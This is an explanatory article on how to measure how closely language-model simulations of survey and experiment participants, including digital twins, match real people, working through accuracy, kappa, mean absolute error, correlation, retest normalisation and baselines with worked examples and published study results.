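# Measuring how closely simulated people match real participants

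## What is being compared: simulated participants and real data

A simulated participant is a language model that researchers prompt or train to answer or act as a person would. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Simulated participants may fill in questionnaires, play economic games, shop on a website or argue with a customer-service bot about a refund. Social scientists use them to try out surveys and experiments before paying for real ones, companies use them for market research, and software developers use them to test products that hold conversations. They have also attracted investment. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) mentions one startup, Simile, that raised $100 million.

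The usefulness of simulated participants depends largely on how closely their behaviour matches that of real people. Fidelity is this closeness, judged on a stated measure. Reference data are the real answers, choices or conversations that the simulation is compared with, and many papers call them ground truth. No single measure fully captures fidelity, and the same simulation can score well on one and poorly on another.

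The problem is older than today's language models. In the 2000s, engineers building spoken booking systems rarely had enough recordings of real users to train them on, so they wrote user simulators, programs that play the human side of a conversation. In *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005), Schatzmann, Georgila and Young proposed checking these simulators turn by turn, against what a real user did at the same point, and over whole collections of dialogues, by length, style and success rate. They found that simple statistics were enough to distinguish the synthetic dialogues from real ones. *Evaluating user simulations with the Cramér–von Mises divergence* (2008) reported that there was still no accepted method of evaluation. Language models entered survey research in 2022, when Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Out of One, Many*, gave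 GPT-3 thousands of short life descriptions taken from real respondents to American surveys, a technique they named silicon sampling. They coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in human groups. They proposed four criteria for it, without numerical thresholds: readers cannot tell the model's text from human text, readers can infer the described person's background from the text, the text follows naturally from the description, and it reproduces the relationships found in human data. By 2023 other researchers were using simulated participants to rerun whole experiments.

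### Making a model act as a person

The simplest method is a persona prompt, a short description of a person, often only demographics, that the model receives before the question. Argyle and colleagues wrote theirs in the first person, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." A persona can also describe a group. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models to answer as a group of Democrats would. If a prompt includes only age, sex, education and party, two people who match on all four get the same prompt, and the model has no information about how else they differ.

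A digital twin is a simulated participant that researchers build from data about one particular real person. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over four survey waves, which took an average of 2.42 hours per person, and published the answers so that others could build twins from them. Peng and colleagues built theirs by placing all of a person's answers, about 128,000 characters, in the prompt. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to talk with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, then built separate simulations from the interviews, from survey answers and from both together. In all these cases, the twins share the same underlying model and differ only in the text it is given. Researchers also have to keep the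 answers they want to predict out of that text, so Park and colleagues withheld the questions they meant to score and removed others that overlapped too closely with the interview. A twin is still "a lossy representation" (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026), since no set of inputs captures a whole person.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on records of human behaviour. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models, including Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments, and Socrates, which was trained on social-science surveys. Fine-tuning can also be combined with the other methods. Park and colleagues trained a model on some participants' interviews and survey answers, then tested it on participants it had not seen. Its training included other people's answers to the test questions, an advantage that a prompted twin lacks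 and that any comparison between the two should mention.

User simulators have also become language models. On τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service software, the simulator receives a written description of a customer's goal, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chats with a software agent that can look up and change bookings. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, point out that simulators in such tests produce the customer's side of the conversation and may also rate the agent afterwards. Some simulators are ordinary chatbots instructed to behave like a customer. Others are models trained on the human turns of real conversations, the approach of *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares both sorts, including simulators trained on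 WildChat and LMSys-Chat, two large collections of real chatbot logs.

### Getting an answer out of the model

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same persona and question can yield different answers on different runs. Researchers deal with this in three main ways, and their choice determines which measures they can use.

Researchers can take one sampled answer from the model. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) did this either by restricting the model's vocabulary to the valid options or by letting it write freely and then having the same model classify what it had written. A single answer has the same form as an entry in a human data file, so it is easy to compare with one person's reply, but it doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain or choosing almost at random.

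A researcher can ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often it picks each option. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes taking five answers per question. This requires few answers but gives coarse estimates, since five answers can only produce shares in steps of 20 percentage points. Meister and colleagues instead told the model to write out 30 answers in a row.

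The researcher can also obtain a probability for each option directly. The model may state the probabilities in its reply, such as 70% "a lot" and 20% "somewhat". With some models, the researcher can also read the token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word. Ahnert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the tokens that stood for the same option, so that "donald" and "Tru" both counted towards Trump. This is harder when a reply opens with "My answer is", because the first word doesn't indicate an option. Some providers also reveal only the 20 most likely tokens.

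The methods can give different results for the same model. In a small demonstration in 2024, Meister and colleagues told a model how biased a coin was and had it simulate the flips. The token probabilities were far from the bias in the prompt, while stated probabilities and written-out sequences of flips came much closer. A fidelity score therefore applies to a model combined with a particular way of questioning it. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) accordingly used token probabilities for base models, which have only learned to continue text, and stated probabilities for models further trained to follow instructions.

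One kind of output can be converted into another, but the conversion loses information. If 100 simulated people each have a 60% probability of answering "agree" and a 40% probability of answering "disagree", recording each person's likeliest answer gives 100% agreement, while averaging the probabilities gives 60%. Ahnert and colleagues used the first procedure to score individuals and the second to score groups. This is sensible, but a reader who sees only one of the two results could get quite a wrong idea of the simulation.

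### The human side of the comparison

Much of the reference data comes from surveys. Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. Some of the questions concern opinions, while others ask people to describe their own personality, judge whether a joke is funny, choose in a moral dilemma or solve a factual problem. What people report about themselves can differ from what they do, which is one reason to look at economic games as well. In the dictator game, for instance, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. Park and colleagues had their participants play five economic games for real stakes. Huang and colleagues used 12,685 choices by 6,279 people, recorded on MobLab, a platform for such games.

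Click and purchase data come from people doing their ordinary shopping. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) uses 31,865 Amazon sessions from 3,526 users, of which 4,432 ended in a purchase. *OPeRA* (2025) covers far fewer shoppers but links their actions to the pages they saw, to a profile of each shopper and, in some cases, to the reasons they gave. Shoppers explained only a small share of their actions, and later projects had a language model write the missing explanations as training material, so many of the reasons in these datasets did not come from the shoppers.

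To study conversations, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to take the simulator's place on 165 τ-bench tasks. The software agent stayed the same, which isolates the effect of replacing the simulated user with a person. But the participants were still playing a part, and real customers may well be angrier than someone following a script about a cancelled flight.

The structure of the reference data matters as much as their subject. In paired data, each simulation represents one real person, so a researcher can compare that person's answers with the simulation's. The studies by Park and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues use this design. With unpaired data, a researcher can compare only groups, such as the percentages of people and of simulations that chose an option. Hu and colleagues publish their data in this form, which also protects participants' privacy. A researcher can also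 use paired data to compare groups, but cannot recover the pairs from group totals. The τ-bench study falls between the two designs because people and simulators share tasks, but no simulator represents a particular participant.

### Levels at which a match can be judged

A simulation can match real participants' individual answers, the distribution of their answers, or the relations among their answers, and evidence that it matches one of these is weak evidence that it matches the others. For example, if the answers in a perfect survey simulation were shuffled among respondents, separately for each question, the share of people choosing each option would stay the same. But the simulation would no longer predict individuals' answers, and it would lose relations such as the link between people's religion and their view of divorce. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*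 (2026) makes a similar point about its own results: models may reproduce a distribution while diverging substantially from individual responses.

Simulations can also be compared with real data at the level of experimental effects. An experimental effect is the difference between people who received some treatment, such as a persuasive message, and people who did not. If a simulation's answers are all half a point too high, this difference can still be exactly right. A simulation can also get each group's average nearly right but greatly exaggerate the difference.

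A conversation may have no fixed set of answers to compare, so researchers compare behavior instead. Zhou and colleagues look at how polite and wordy users are, how much information they give at once, whether they ask for clarification, and how they react when the agent makes a mistake.

The last level is the decision that the simulation is meant to inform. A company choosing between two advertisements may only need to know which one is better, and a fairly poor simulation could be enough for that. Engineers have long judged user simulators by training a system on the simulator and then testing how good the system is, which *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) calls indirect evaluation. How much fidelity a decision requires depends on what happens after the simulation. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) separates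 exploratory uses, such as picking which experiment to run on people, from confirmatory ones, in which the simulated result itself has to support a conclusion. In exploratory uses, the later human study may reveal an error in the simulation. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) instead distinguishes forecasts from measurements. An election forecast can eventually be checked against the vote count, but there is no such count for checking a measurement of public opinion.

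### Why a score needs a baseline

In the version of OPeRA that *Customer-R1* (2025) uses, 86.3% of recorded actions are clicks. A program that always outputs "click" would therefore score higher than a simulated shopper that predicts the right type of action 85% of the time. The score of such a trivial predictor is a baseline. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects a good simulation or an easy task.

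Which baseline to choose depends on the claim. Random answers show what score a predictor would get with no information. Giving everyone the most common answer is a harder baseline to beat for claims about individuals, but it has the advantage of using existing survey data to identify that answer. For digital twins, Peng and colleagues add two informative comparisons. One is an "empty persona", the same prompt for every respondent with no personal information, and the other is a prompt with demographics only. If the full twin does no better than these, the hours of questionnaires have added nothing on that measure. For experiments, the natural baseline is a prediction of no effect. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows that this prediction can pass a test of agreement with human results whenever the human effect is small and precisely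 estimated.

The baseline also has to suit the level of comparison. Predicting the most common answer for everyone can be hard to beat when each person is scored separately, but it usually gives a very poor estimate of the distribution of answers because it puts the entire population on one option.

### A ten-person example

The following invented data show how the measures work. Ten people say how far they agree with a statement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The same people answer again later, and a digital twin of each person gives one sampled answer.

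| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Retest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Simulation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The data are paired, so each column belongs to one person. The first answers are the reference data unless otherwise noted. A simple baseline would give everyone a 3, the most common first answer. The retest is included for cases like person 10, who first answered 5 but gave the same answer as the twin, 4, the second time.

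## Person by person: exact match, mean absolute error and normalised distance

The simplest score for paired data is exact-match accuracy, the share of answers on which the simulation and the person agree exactly. In the ten-person example, the twins agree with persons 4, 5 and 8, for an accuracy of 0.30.

Exact match suits questions whose options have no order, such as which religion someone belongs to. On a rating scale it loses information, because a twin that answers 4 for a person who answered 5 gets the same zero as a twin that answers 1. When answers are skewed, the score is also hard to interpret without a baseline, as with the shopping clicks. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) warns of this problem for digital twins that predicted ratings of messages on a five-point scale. The ten-person example has the same problem, since giving everyone a 3 also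 scores 0.30.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of people who chose an option multiplied by the share of twins that chose it, summed over all options. The shares of people answering 2, 3 and 4 are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shares of twins are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. No twin answers 1 or 5, so those options add nothing to the sum. Chance agreement is 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.25, and kappa is (0.30 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.07. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If every twin answers 3, kappa is exactly 0.

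Kappa is only 0.07 for these twins, even though they are never more than one step off, because ordinary kappa, like exact match, treats all misses alike. A weighted kappa, which counts each miss in proportion to its size, is 0.38.

The message study also reported macro-F1, which scores each answer option separately and averages the scores, so that a rare answer counts as much as a popular one. The score for an option is twice the number of times the simulation chose it correctly, divided by the total number of times the simulation and the people chose it. The twins in the example get 0.17 and the all-3s predictor gets 0.09. Both scores are low because neither is right about anyone who answered 1, 2 or 5.

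### Measuring the size of the miss

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between simulated and real answers, regardless of direction. Seven of the ten twins are off by one step and three match exactly, so the MAE is 0.7 scale steps.

An error of 0.7 means one thing on a five-point scale and another on a slider from 0 to 100. To average over different questions, researchers divide the MAE by the range of the scale, which is the highest option minus the lowest. For a 1 to 5 scale the range is 4, and the normalised distance is 0.7 / 4 = 0.175. Many papers then subtract this from 1:

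similarity = 1 − MAE / range

The twins' similarity is 0.825. Papers often call this number "accuracy" too, so one paper could report the same ten twins as 30% accurate and another as 82.5% accurate.

*Synthetic Personalities* built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household panel and tested them on 183 questions, scoring similarity by a rule that depends on the kind of question. If the options have no order, the twin gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the options are ordered, it loses credit for every step it is off, so answering 6 for a person who said 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. For numerical answers, the paper divides the gap between the two answers by the range of the quantity. On a yes/no question, similarity and exact match are the same. An average over a whole questionnaire therefore mixes strict and lenient scoring, and can change with the mix of questions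 even if the twins are equally good.

### Why similarity scores start high

A twin scores 0 on a five-point scale only if it answers 5 for someone who said 1, or the reverse. If the person said 3, the worst answer is two steps away and still scores 0.50. Random answers miss by an average of 2 steps for people at either end of the scale, 1.4 for people who said 2 or 4, and 1.2 for people who said 3. Over the ten people, the average miss is 1.52 steps, so a predictor with no information about them still gets a similarity of 0.62 out of 1.

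The table compares the twins with three simple predictors. The "shuffled" predictor randomly reassigns the ten real answers among the ten people. The figures for shuffled and random answers are expected values.

| Predictor | Exact match | MAE | Similarity | Correlation across people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 3 for everyone | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.75 | undefined | 0 |
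| Real answers, shuffled | 0.22 | 1.40 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Random answers | 0.20 | 1.52 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |

The shuffled answers have exactly the right distribution, yet they score well below a predictor that gives everyone the same answer. This happens with absolute error in general because, when a person's answer is uncertain, the prediction with the smallest expected error is the median of the plausible answers, which usually lies towards the middle. So researchers who choose a simulation by its MAE or similarity will tend to pick one whose answers vary too little.

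The high starting point also makes real differences look small. Compared with giving everyone a 3, the twins cut the average error by 30%, from 1.0 to 0.7, but similarity only rises from 0.75 to 0.825. The effect is stronger when people use a small part of a wide scale. If a question allows any number from 0 to 100 and everybody answers between 0 and 20, a predictor that always says 10 will have a similarity of at least 0.90. I would rather see the share of the baseline's error that a simulation removes, which readers can calculate if a paper gives scores for both the simulation and the baseline.

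Random answers are a weak baseline here. Chiappone, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Large Language Models as simulative agents for neurodivergent adult psychometric profiles*, had two models fill in four questionnaires about autism and attention problems on behalf of 26 Italian adults, using a written interview with each. Both models beat random responses on all four questionnaires, but a model that gave all 26 people the same sensible answers might well have done so too.

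### Correlation across people

Correlation measures something that MAE can miss: whether the twins of people with higher answers also give higher answers. For one question, let x be each person's answer and y the twin's. The usual (Pearson) correlation is

r = Σ(x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / √[Σ(x − mean of x)² × Σ(y − mean of y)²]

The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. In the example it is 6.4 / √(15.6 × 4.1) = 0.80, which is high because the twins' answers put people in roughly the right order, even though they rarely match the exact answers.

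Correlation does not depend on the overall level of the answers. If every twin answered one step higher, the correlation would still be 0.80, but the MAE would rise to 1.1, making the twins worse than the all-3s predictor. For a predictor that always gives the same answer, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero. *Synthetic Personalities* records such cases as 0.

Researchers who average correlations over many questions usually apply Fisher's z-transformation first. They convert each r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], average the z values and convert the mean back to r. This gives more weight to strong correlations, so 0.2 and 0.9 average to 0.68 instead of 0.55.

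Similarity and correlation can respond to different improvements. *Synthetic Personalities* gave models a person's past answers either as a written summary or as the original questions and answers. Averaged over the other settings, the original answers raised similarity by 6.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 7.2 for Ministral 3 compared with summaries, but correlation changed by no more than 0.03 for any model. One likely reason is that summaries lose exact positions on a scale. For a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away, one woman had chosen "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, but her summary said only that she does not react annoyed. Letting the models reason before answering hardly changed similarity, but it raised correlation by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, though not for Ministral 3.

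### Correlation within one person

Researchers can also correlate each person's answers with their twin's across questions, then average the correlations over people. The result is often much higher than a correlation across people, but this may have nothing to do with how well the twins capture individuals. Nearly everyone agrees with certain statements and rejects certain others, so different people's answers follow a largely similar pattern.

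Suppose a simulation gives everybody the answers 5, 4, 2 and 1 to four statements. One person really answered 5, 4, 3 and 1, and another answered 4, 5, 2 and 2. Across the four statements, the simulated answers have a correlation of 0.96 with the first person's answers and 0.85 with the second's, even though the simulation gives both people the same answers and so cannot distinguish between them.

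Something like this seems to happen with personality scores. Park and colleagues compared simulated and real scores on the Big Five, a standard set of five personality traits. They computed the correlation within each person, so each correlation rests on only five pairs of numbers. Simulations given only demographics reached an average correlation of 0.73, but their MAE was 0.65 on the 1 to 5 scale, the same as assigning every person the sample average. Most of that 0.73 could therefore reflect the typical profile. Adding interviews and survey answers to the prompt raised the correlation to 0.86 and lowered the MAE to 0.47, so the model had clearly learned something about individuals. A useful baseline for any within-person correlation would be the correlation obtained by predicting the average profile for everyone.

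### Nineteen studies of digital twins

These distinctions matter for reading *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which *Science Advances* published in revised form in 2026 as *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The paper reports 19 preregistered studies, meaning that the researchers fixed the outcomes and analyses in advance. The studies covered subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms, luxury goods, political news and creativity. Some repeated published experiments, while others were new, so their results were less likely to be in the model's training data. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, 1,784 different people took part.

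The studies ran from April to June 2025, with participants from the panel that Toubia and colleagues had already questioned at length. For each participant, the researchers turned the completed survey into text, removed the answers, and gave it to GPT-4.1 together with that person's earlier answers. If the person had been randomly assigned one version of a question, the twin got the same version.

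The study measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or how likely they were to apply for a job. "Accuracy" is the similarity defined above, one minus the mean absolute gap divided by the outcome's range. It excludes three open-ended outcomes that had no natural range. The researchers calculated the correlation across people for each outcome, then averaged the correlations using Fisher's transformation. The table compares the full twins with the demographics-only prompt, the empty persona and random answers.

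| Information given to the model | Accuracy (similarity) | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins are about three quarters accurate, which is not significantly better than the demographic twins (p = 0.37), and their error is only about 5% lower than when the model is given no information about the person. The correlation results are somewhat better. Correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and it rises with each addition of information to the prompt. There is a small correlation even without personal information, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version.

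For one outcome, a rating of how much people felt a lack of control, moving from demographics to the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example of two demographically similar people who answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one, so the MAE is the same, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. Knowing the order could help a company decide which customers to approach first, but would be of little use to someone who needs to know what a given customer thinks.

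A correlation of 0.2 is poor in absolute terms, but human answers to new questions are hard to predict by any method. The researchers also trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method based on decision trees, on the same personal data plus real answers to the question being predicted. Even with training data from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. It needed data from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, and only about 75 to match their accuracy, while the twins were given nobody's answers to the new question. So part of the weakness lies in the personal data, which apparently don't contain much about how people will respond in these studies.

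Changing the model did not help much either. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, versions of Gemini up to Gemini 3 Pro, and a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's data. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, with its randomness setting at zero, had the best overall results, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five distortions. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that twins differ from each other less than people do. On average, a full twin's answers were 0.175 of the range away from those of a model with no personal information, but 0.252 away from those of the person it was meant to represent.

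The second is stereotyping. The full twins were closer still, at 0.132, to twins that knew only demographics. I find this comparison less conclusive than it looks, because answers from the same model share that model's tendencies, and people's answers contain noise that no twin could predict. Some of the closeness would probably remain even if the twins made good use of the personal data. Stronger evidence of stereotyping is that the full twins were not meaningfully more accurate than the demographics-only twins.

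The researchers report representation bias: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. They use "ideological bias" for errors that lean in a consistent direction. Twins trusted other people more than the participants did, were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and were less bothered by targeted online advertising.

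The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly when people got them wrong, and they did not reproduce some well-known errors of judgment. One exception was the default effect, which is people's tendency to stay with whatever option is preselected. The twins showed it strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. The researchers suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the classic version.

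### Evidence from twins that did better

Park and colleagues come closest to answering this, having repeated some of these tests with Claude Opus 5.5. They scored the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and backgrounds, by exact match, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the 0.748 above. Random guessing got 35% of 150 questions right, and choosing the most common answer to each got 59.3%. Simulations given only demographics were barely better, at 60.4%. Adding both the interview and the survey answers raised this to 72.8%, while the participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later.

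The richer simulations also passed the test for individuation. Simulations given only demographics agreed with an uninformed model on 75% of answers and with their own person on 61%. Those given the interview and survey answers agreed with the uninformed model on 64% and with their own person on 73%. The stereotyping result reversed by a smaller margin, with the richer simulations agreeing with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a demographic prediction. Three of the researchers co-founded the simulation startup Simile, and a fourth holds equity in it. They state that they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed, and made the revisions afterwards.

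*Synthetic Personalities* supports the same conclusion. Its Qwen 3 twins had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.66 without personal data and 0.762 with all the available answers. That increase removes about 31% of the remaining error, compared with 5% for the American twins. The best correlation across people was 0.590, about three times the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found. Only one of the three models gave answers clearly less varied than the panel's. The gains were concentrated on hard questions, where the uninformed model did badly. On the easiest third of questions, similarity was already about 0.88 with demographics alone, so it had little room to rise.

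A better model could explain part of the large difference between these results, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason. Park and colleagues got 69.0% from Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, when they gave it the same interviews and survey answers without further training.

The questions are a more likely explanation. In the German study, more than half of the test questions concerned migration, housing or employment, and under 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. Someone's other answers about their job or home often narrow down the likely answers considerably. Park and colleagues likewise took the survey answers in their prompt from the same survey as the test questions. In their interviews, participants stated the answer to about one in ten test questions and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. The 19 American studies, by contrast, mostly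 asked people to react to something new.

Results from the economic games support this reading, since the games are quite unlike anything in the interviews or the survey. On a scale from 0 to 1, the MAE in the games was 0.27 for simulations given only demographics, 0.29 for those given both the interview and survey answers, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone.

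## How consistent people are with themselves: retest scores as a yardstick

People often change their answer when someone asks them the same question again. They may hesitate between two neighbouring options, misread the question or change their minds. In the ten-person example, persons 3, 6 and 10 each moved one step at the retest. The other seven gave the same answer both times, so the retest agreement is 0.70. Exact match does not account for this inconsistency, as the case of person 10 showed.

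Normalised accuracy allows for this by dividing one score by the other:

normalised accuracy = simulation accuracy / retest agreement

For the ten twins, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. A ratio of 1 would mean the twins match people's first answers as often as people's own retest answers do. The choice of reference answers can matter a lot in a small sample. These twins match three people's first answers but six people's retest answers.

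### The study of 1,052 Americans

The study by Park and colleagues shows how much results depend on this yardstick. In the summer of 2024, 1,458 people from an online panel received $60 each for completing a two-hour interview, surveys, economic games and experiments. Two weeks later, the researchers offered them another $30 to repeat everything except the interview, and the 1,052 who returned make up the sample. It resembles the US adult population in most respects, but only 2.3% had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%.

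The current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, builds five simulations of each participant from different information:

- **Demographic:** age, sex, race, party and political ideology.
- **Persona:** a short paragraph that the participant wrote about themselves.
- **Survey:** the participant's answers to the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire.
- **Interview:** the full transcript.
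- **Combined:** the transcript and the survey answers.

When predicting an answer, the researchers remove only that question from the prompt. For personality, they remove every question about the trait being predicted. Dropping the survey questions that overlapped with the interview left 150 of the 177.

The interview and survey simulations were about equally accurate, at 69.4% and 69.3%. The interview simulations did better on facts and behaviour, with a kappa of 0.46 compared with 0.33, while the survey simulations did better on political attitudes, with 0.36 compared with 0.28. Combining the two sources raised accuracy to 72.8%. Much of the interview seems to be redundant for this purpose, since deleting a random 80% of it only lowered the interview simulations' accuracy to 67.1%.

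Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on interviews and surveys gave the best result, 75.2%. The same training with demographics alone gave 62.2%, so most of the benefit depended on detailed personal data. A conventional decision-tree model reached 72.6% from the survey answers and demographics, about the same as the combined simulation. Like the fine-tuned model, the decision trees were trained on other participants' answers to the test questions. They reached 69.8% with answers from only 200 people.

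### Measuring the gain over a baseline

The combined simulation's normalised accuracy of 72.8 / 79.5 = 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question is right 59.3% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 59.3 / 79.5 = 0.75. Normalising raises every score by the same factor, so a simulation can reach 0.75 without using any information about individuals.

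A more informative measure is the share of the distance between the baseline and the retest that the simulation covers:

gain = (simulation − baseline) / (retest − baseline)

For the combined simulation, this is (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67. The table gives both measures, calculated from the rounded accuracies.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Gain over most common answer |
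|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Persona simulation | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Demographic simulation | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Survey simulation | 69.3% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Interview simulation | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Combined simulation | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned model, interviews and surveys | 75.2% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

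The demographic simulation closes only a twentieth of the gap between the baseline and retest scores, even though its normalised accuracy of 0.76 looks respectable.

The gain depends on the baseline, so a paper has to state which one it uses. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) argues for a stricter baseline that uses part of the real data to estimate how answers vary with demographics, then predicts the remaining people's answers from that estimate. Park and colleagues trained a similar predictor on five demographic facts, and it was right 62.1% of the time, more often than the demographic simulation. Using this predictor as the baseline lowers the combined simulation's gain from 0.67 to 0.61.

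In the ten-person example, the twins' gain is 0, because giving everyone a 3 also scores 0.30. The same calculation works for errors. The all-3s predictor has an MAE of 1.0, the twins 0.7 and the retest 0.3, so the twins remove 0.3 of a possible 0.7, or 43%. (It is a coincidence that this equals their normalised accuracy.)

### The 85% headline of 2024

The first version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, became known for finding that simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants' own retest. The interview simulations, then built with GPT-4o, got 68.85% of answers right, and participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers. Dividing the first score by the second gives 85%, which readers could easily mistake for the share of answers the simulations got right.

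That version scored all 177 questions. On the 150 left after removing near-duplicates, the GPT-4o interview simulations have an accuracy of 65.6% and a normalised accuracy of 0.83. Their gain over guessing the most common answer is only 0.31. The GPT-4o demographic simulations, at 56.2%, are less accurate than guessing the most common answer, although their normalised accuracy is 0.71.

The 2024 version also found that interviews were clearly better than surveys, which is no longer the case. In a test on 100 people, simulations built from surveys and games had a normalised accuracy of 0.76. For that test, the researchers removed every question in the same category as the one they were predicting, but in the main analysis they now remove only the question itself. Under this looser rule, GPT-4o survey simulations score 0.82, almost level with interviews. The rule probably accounts for much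 of the change, since a person's answer to one question about abortion, say, is a strong clue to their answer to the next. The looser rule is right for filling gaps in an existing survey, where closely related answers are available, and the stricter one is right for asking about a new subject, where they aren't.

### Personality scores

Normalising can produce larger errors with correlations. The table gives Park and colleagues' Big Five results, with the average correlation within each person and the MAE on the 1 to 5 scale.

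| Predictor | Correlation within a person | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average for everyone | not reported | 0.65 |
| Demographic simulation | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Persona simulation | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Survey simulation | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Interview simulation | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Combined simulation | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Participants two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The combined simulation is clearly less accurate than the retest on both measures, yet its normalised correlation is 1.00. Dividing the simulation's correlation of 0.86 by the retest's 0.95 would give 0.91, but the study calculates a ratio for each person and averages the ratios. This makes the result sensitive to people with low retest correlations. For example, someone whose scores correlate 0.8 with the simulation's but only 0.4 with their own retest contributes a ratio of 2. In the 2024 version, the ratios averaged 0.80 with a standard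 deviation of 1.88. Compared with using the sample average, the combined simulation reduces MAE by 0.18 out of a possible 0.35, or about half.

Interview and survey simulations have almost the same correlation, so they are about equally good at showing which of a person's traits are high and which are low. The interview simulations are further off on the person's overall level and exaggerate the differences between traits, but correlation doesn't measure either error.

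Across people, which is the harder test, the interview simulations' correlation is only 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the retest.

### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

It is tempting to treat the retest as the best score that any simulation could get. But suppose someone answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, independently on each occasion. They give the same answer twice with probability

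0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

If a person answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, their retest agreement is 0.68. A predictor that always predicts A is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18. A simulation that imitated the person perfectly, by giving A and B at the same rates, would be right only 68% of the time. The predictor can score above 1 because the retest compares two noisy answers, while the predictor adds no noise of its own.

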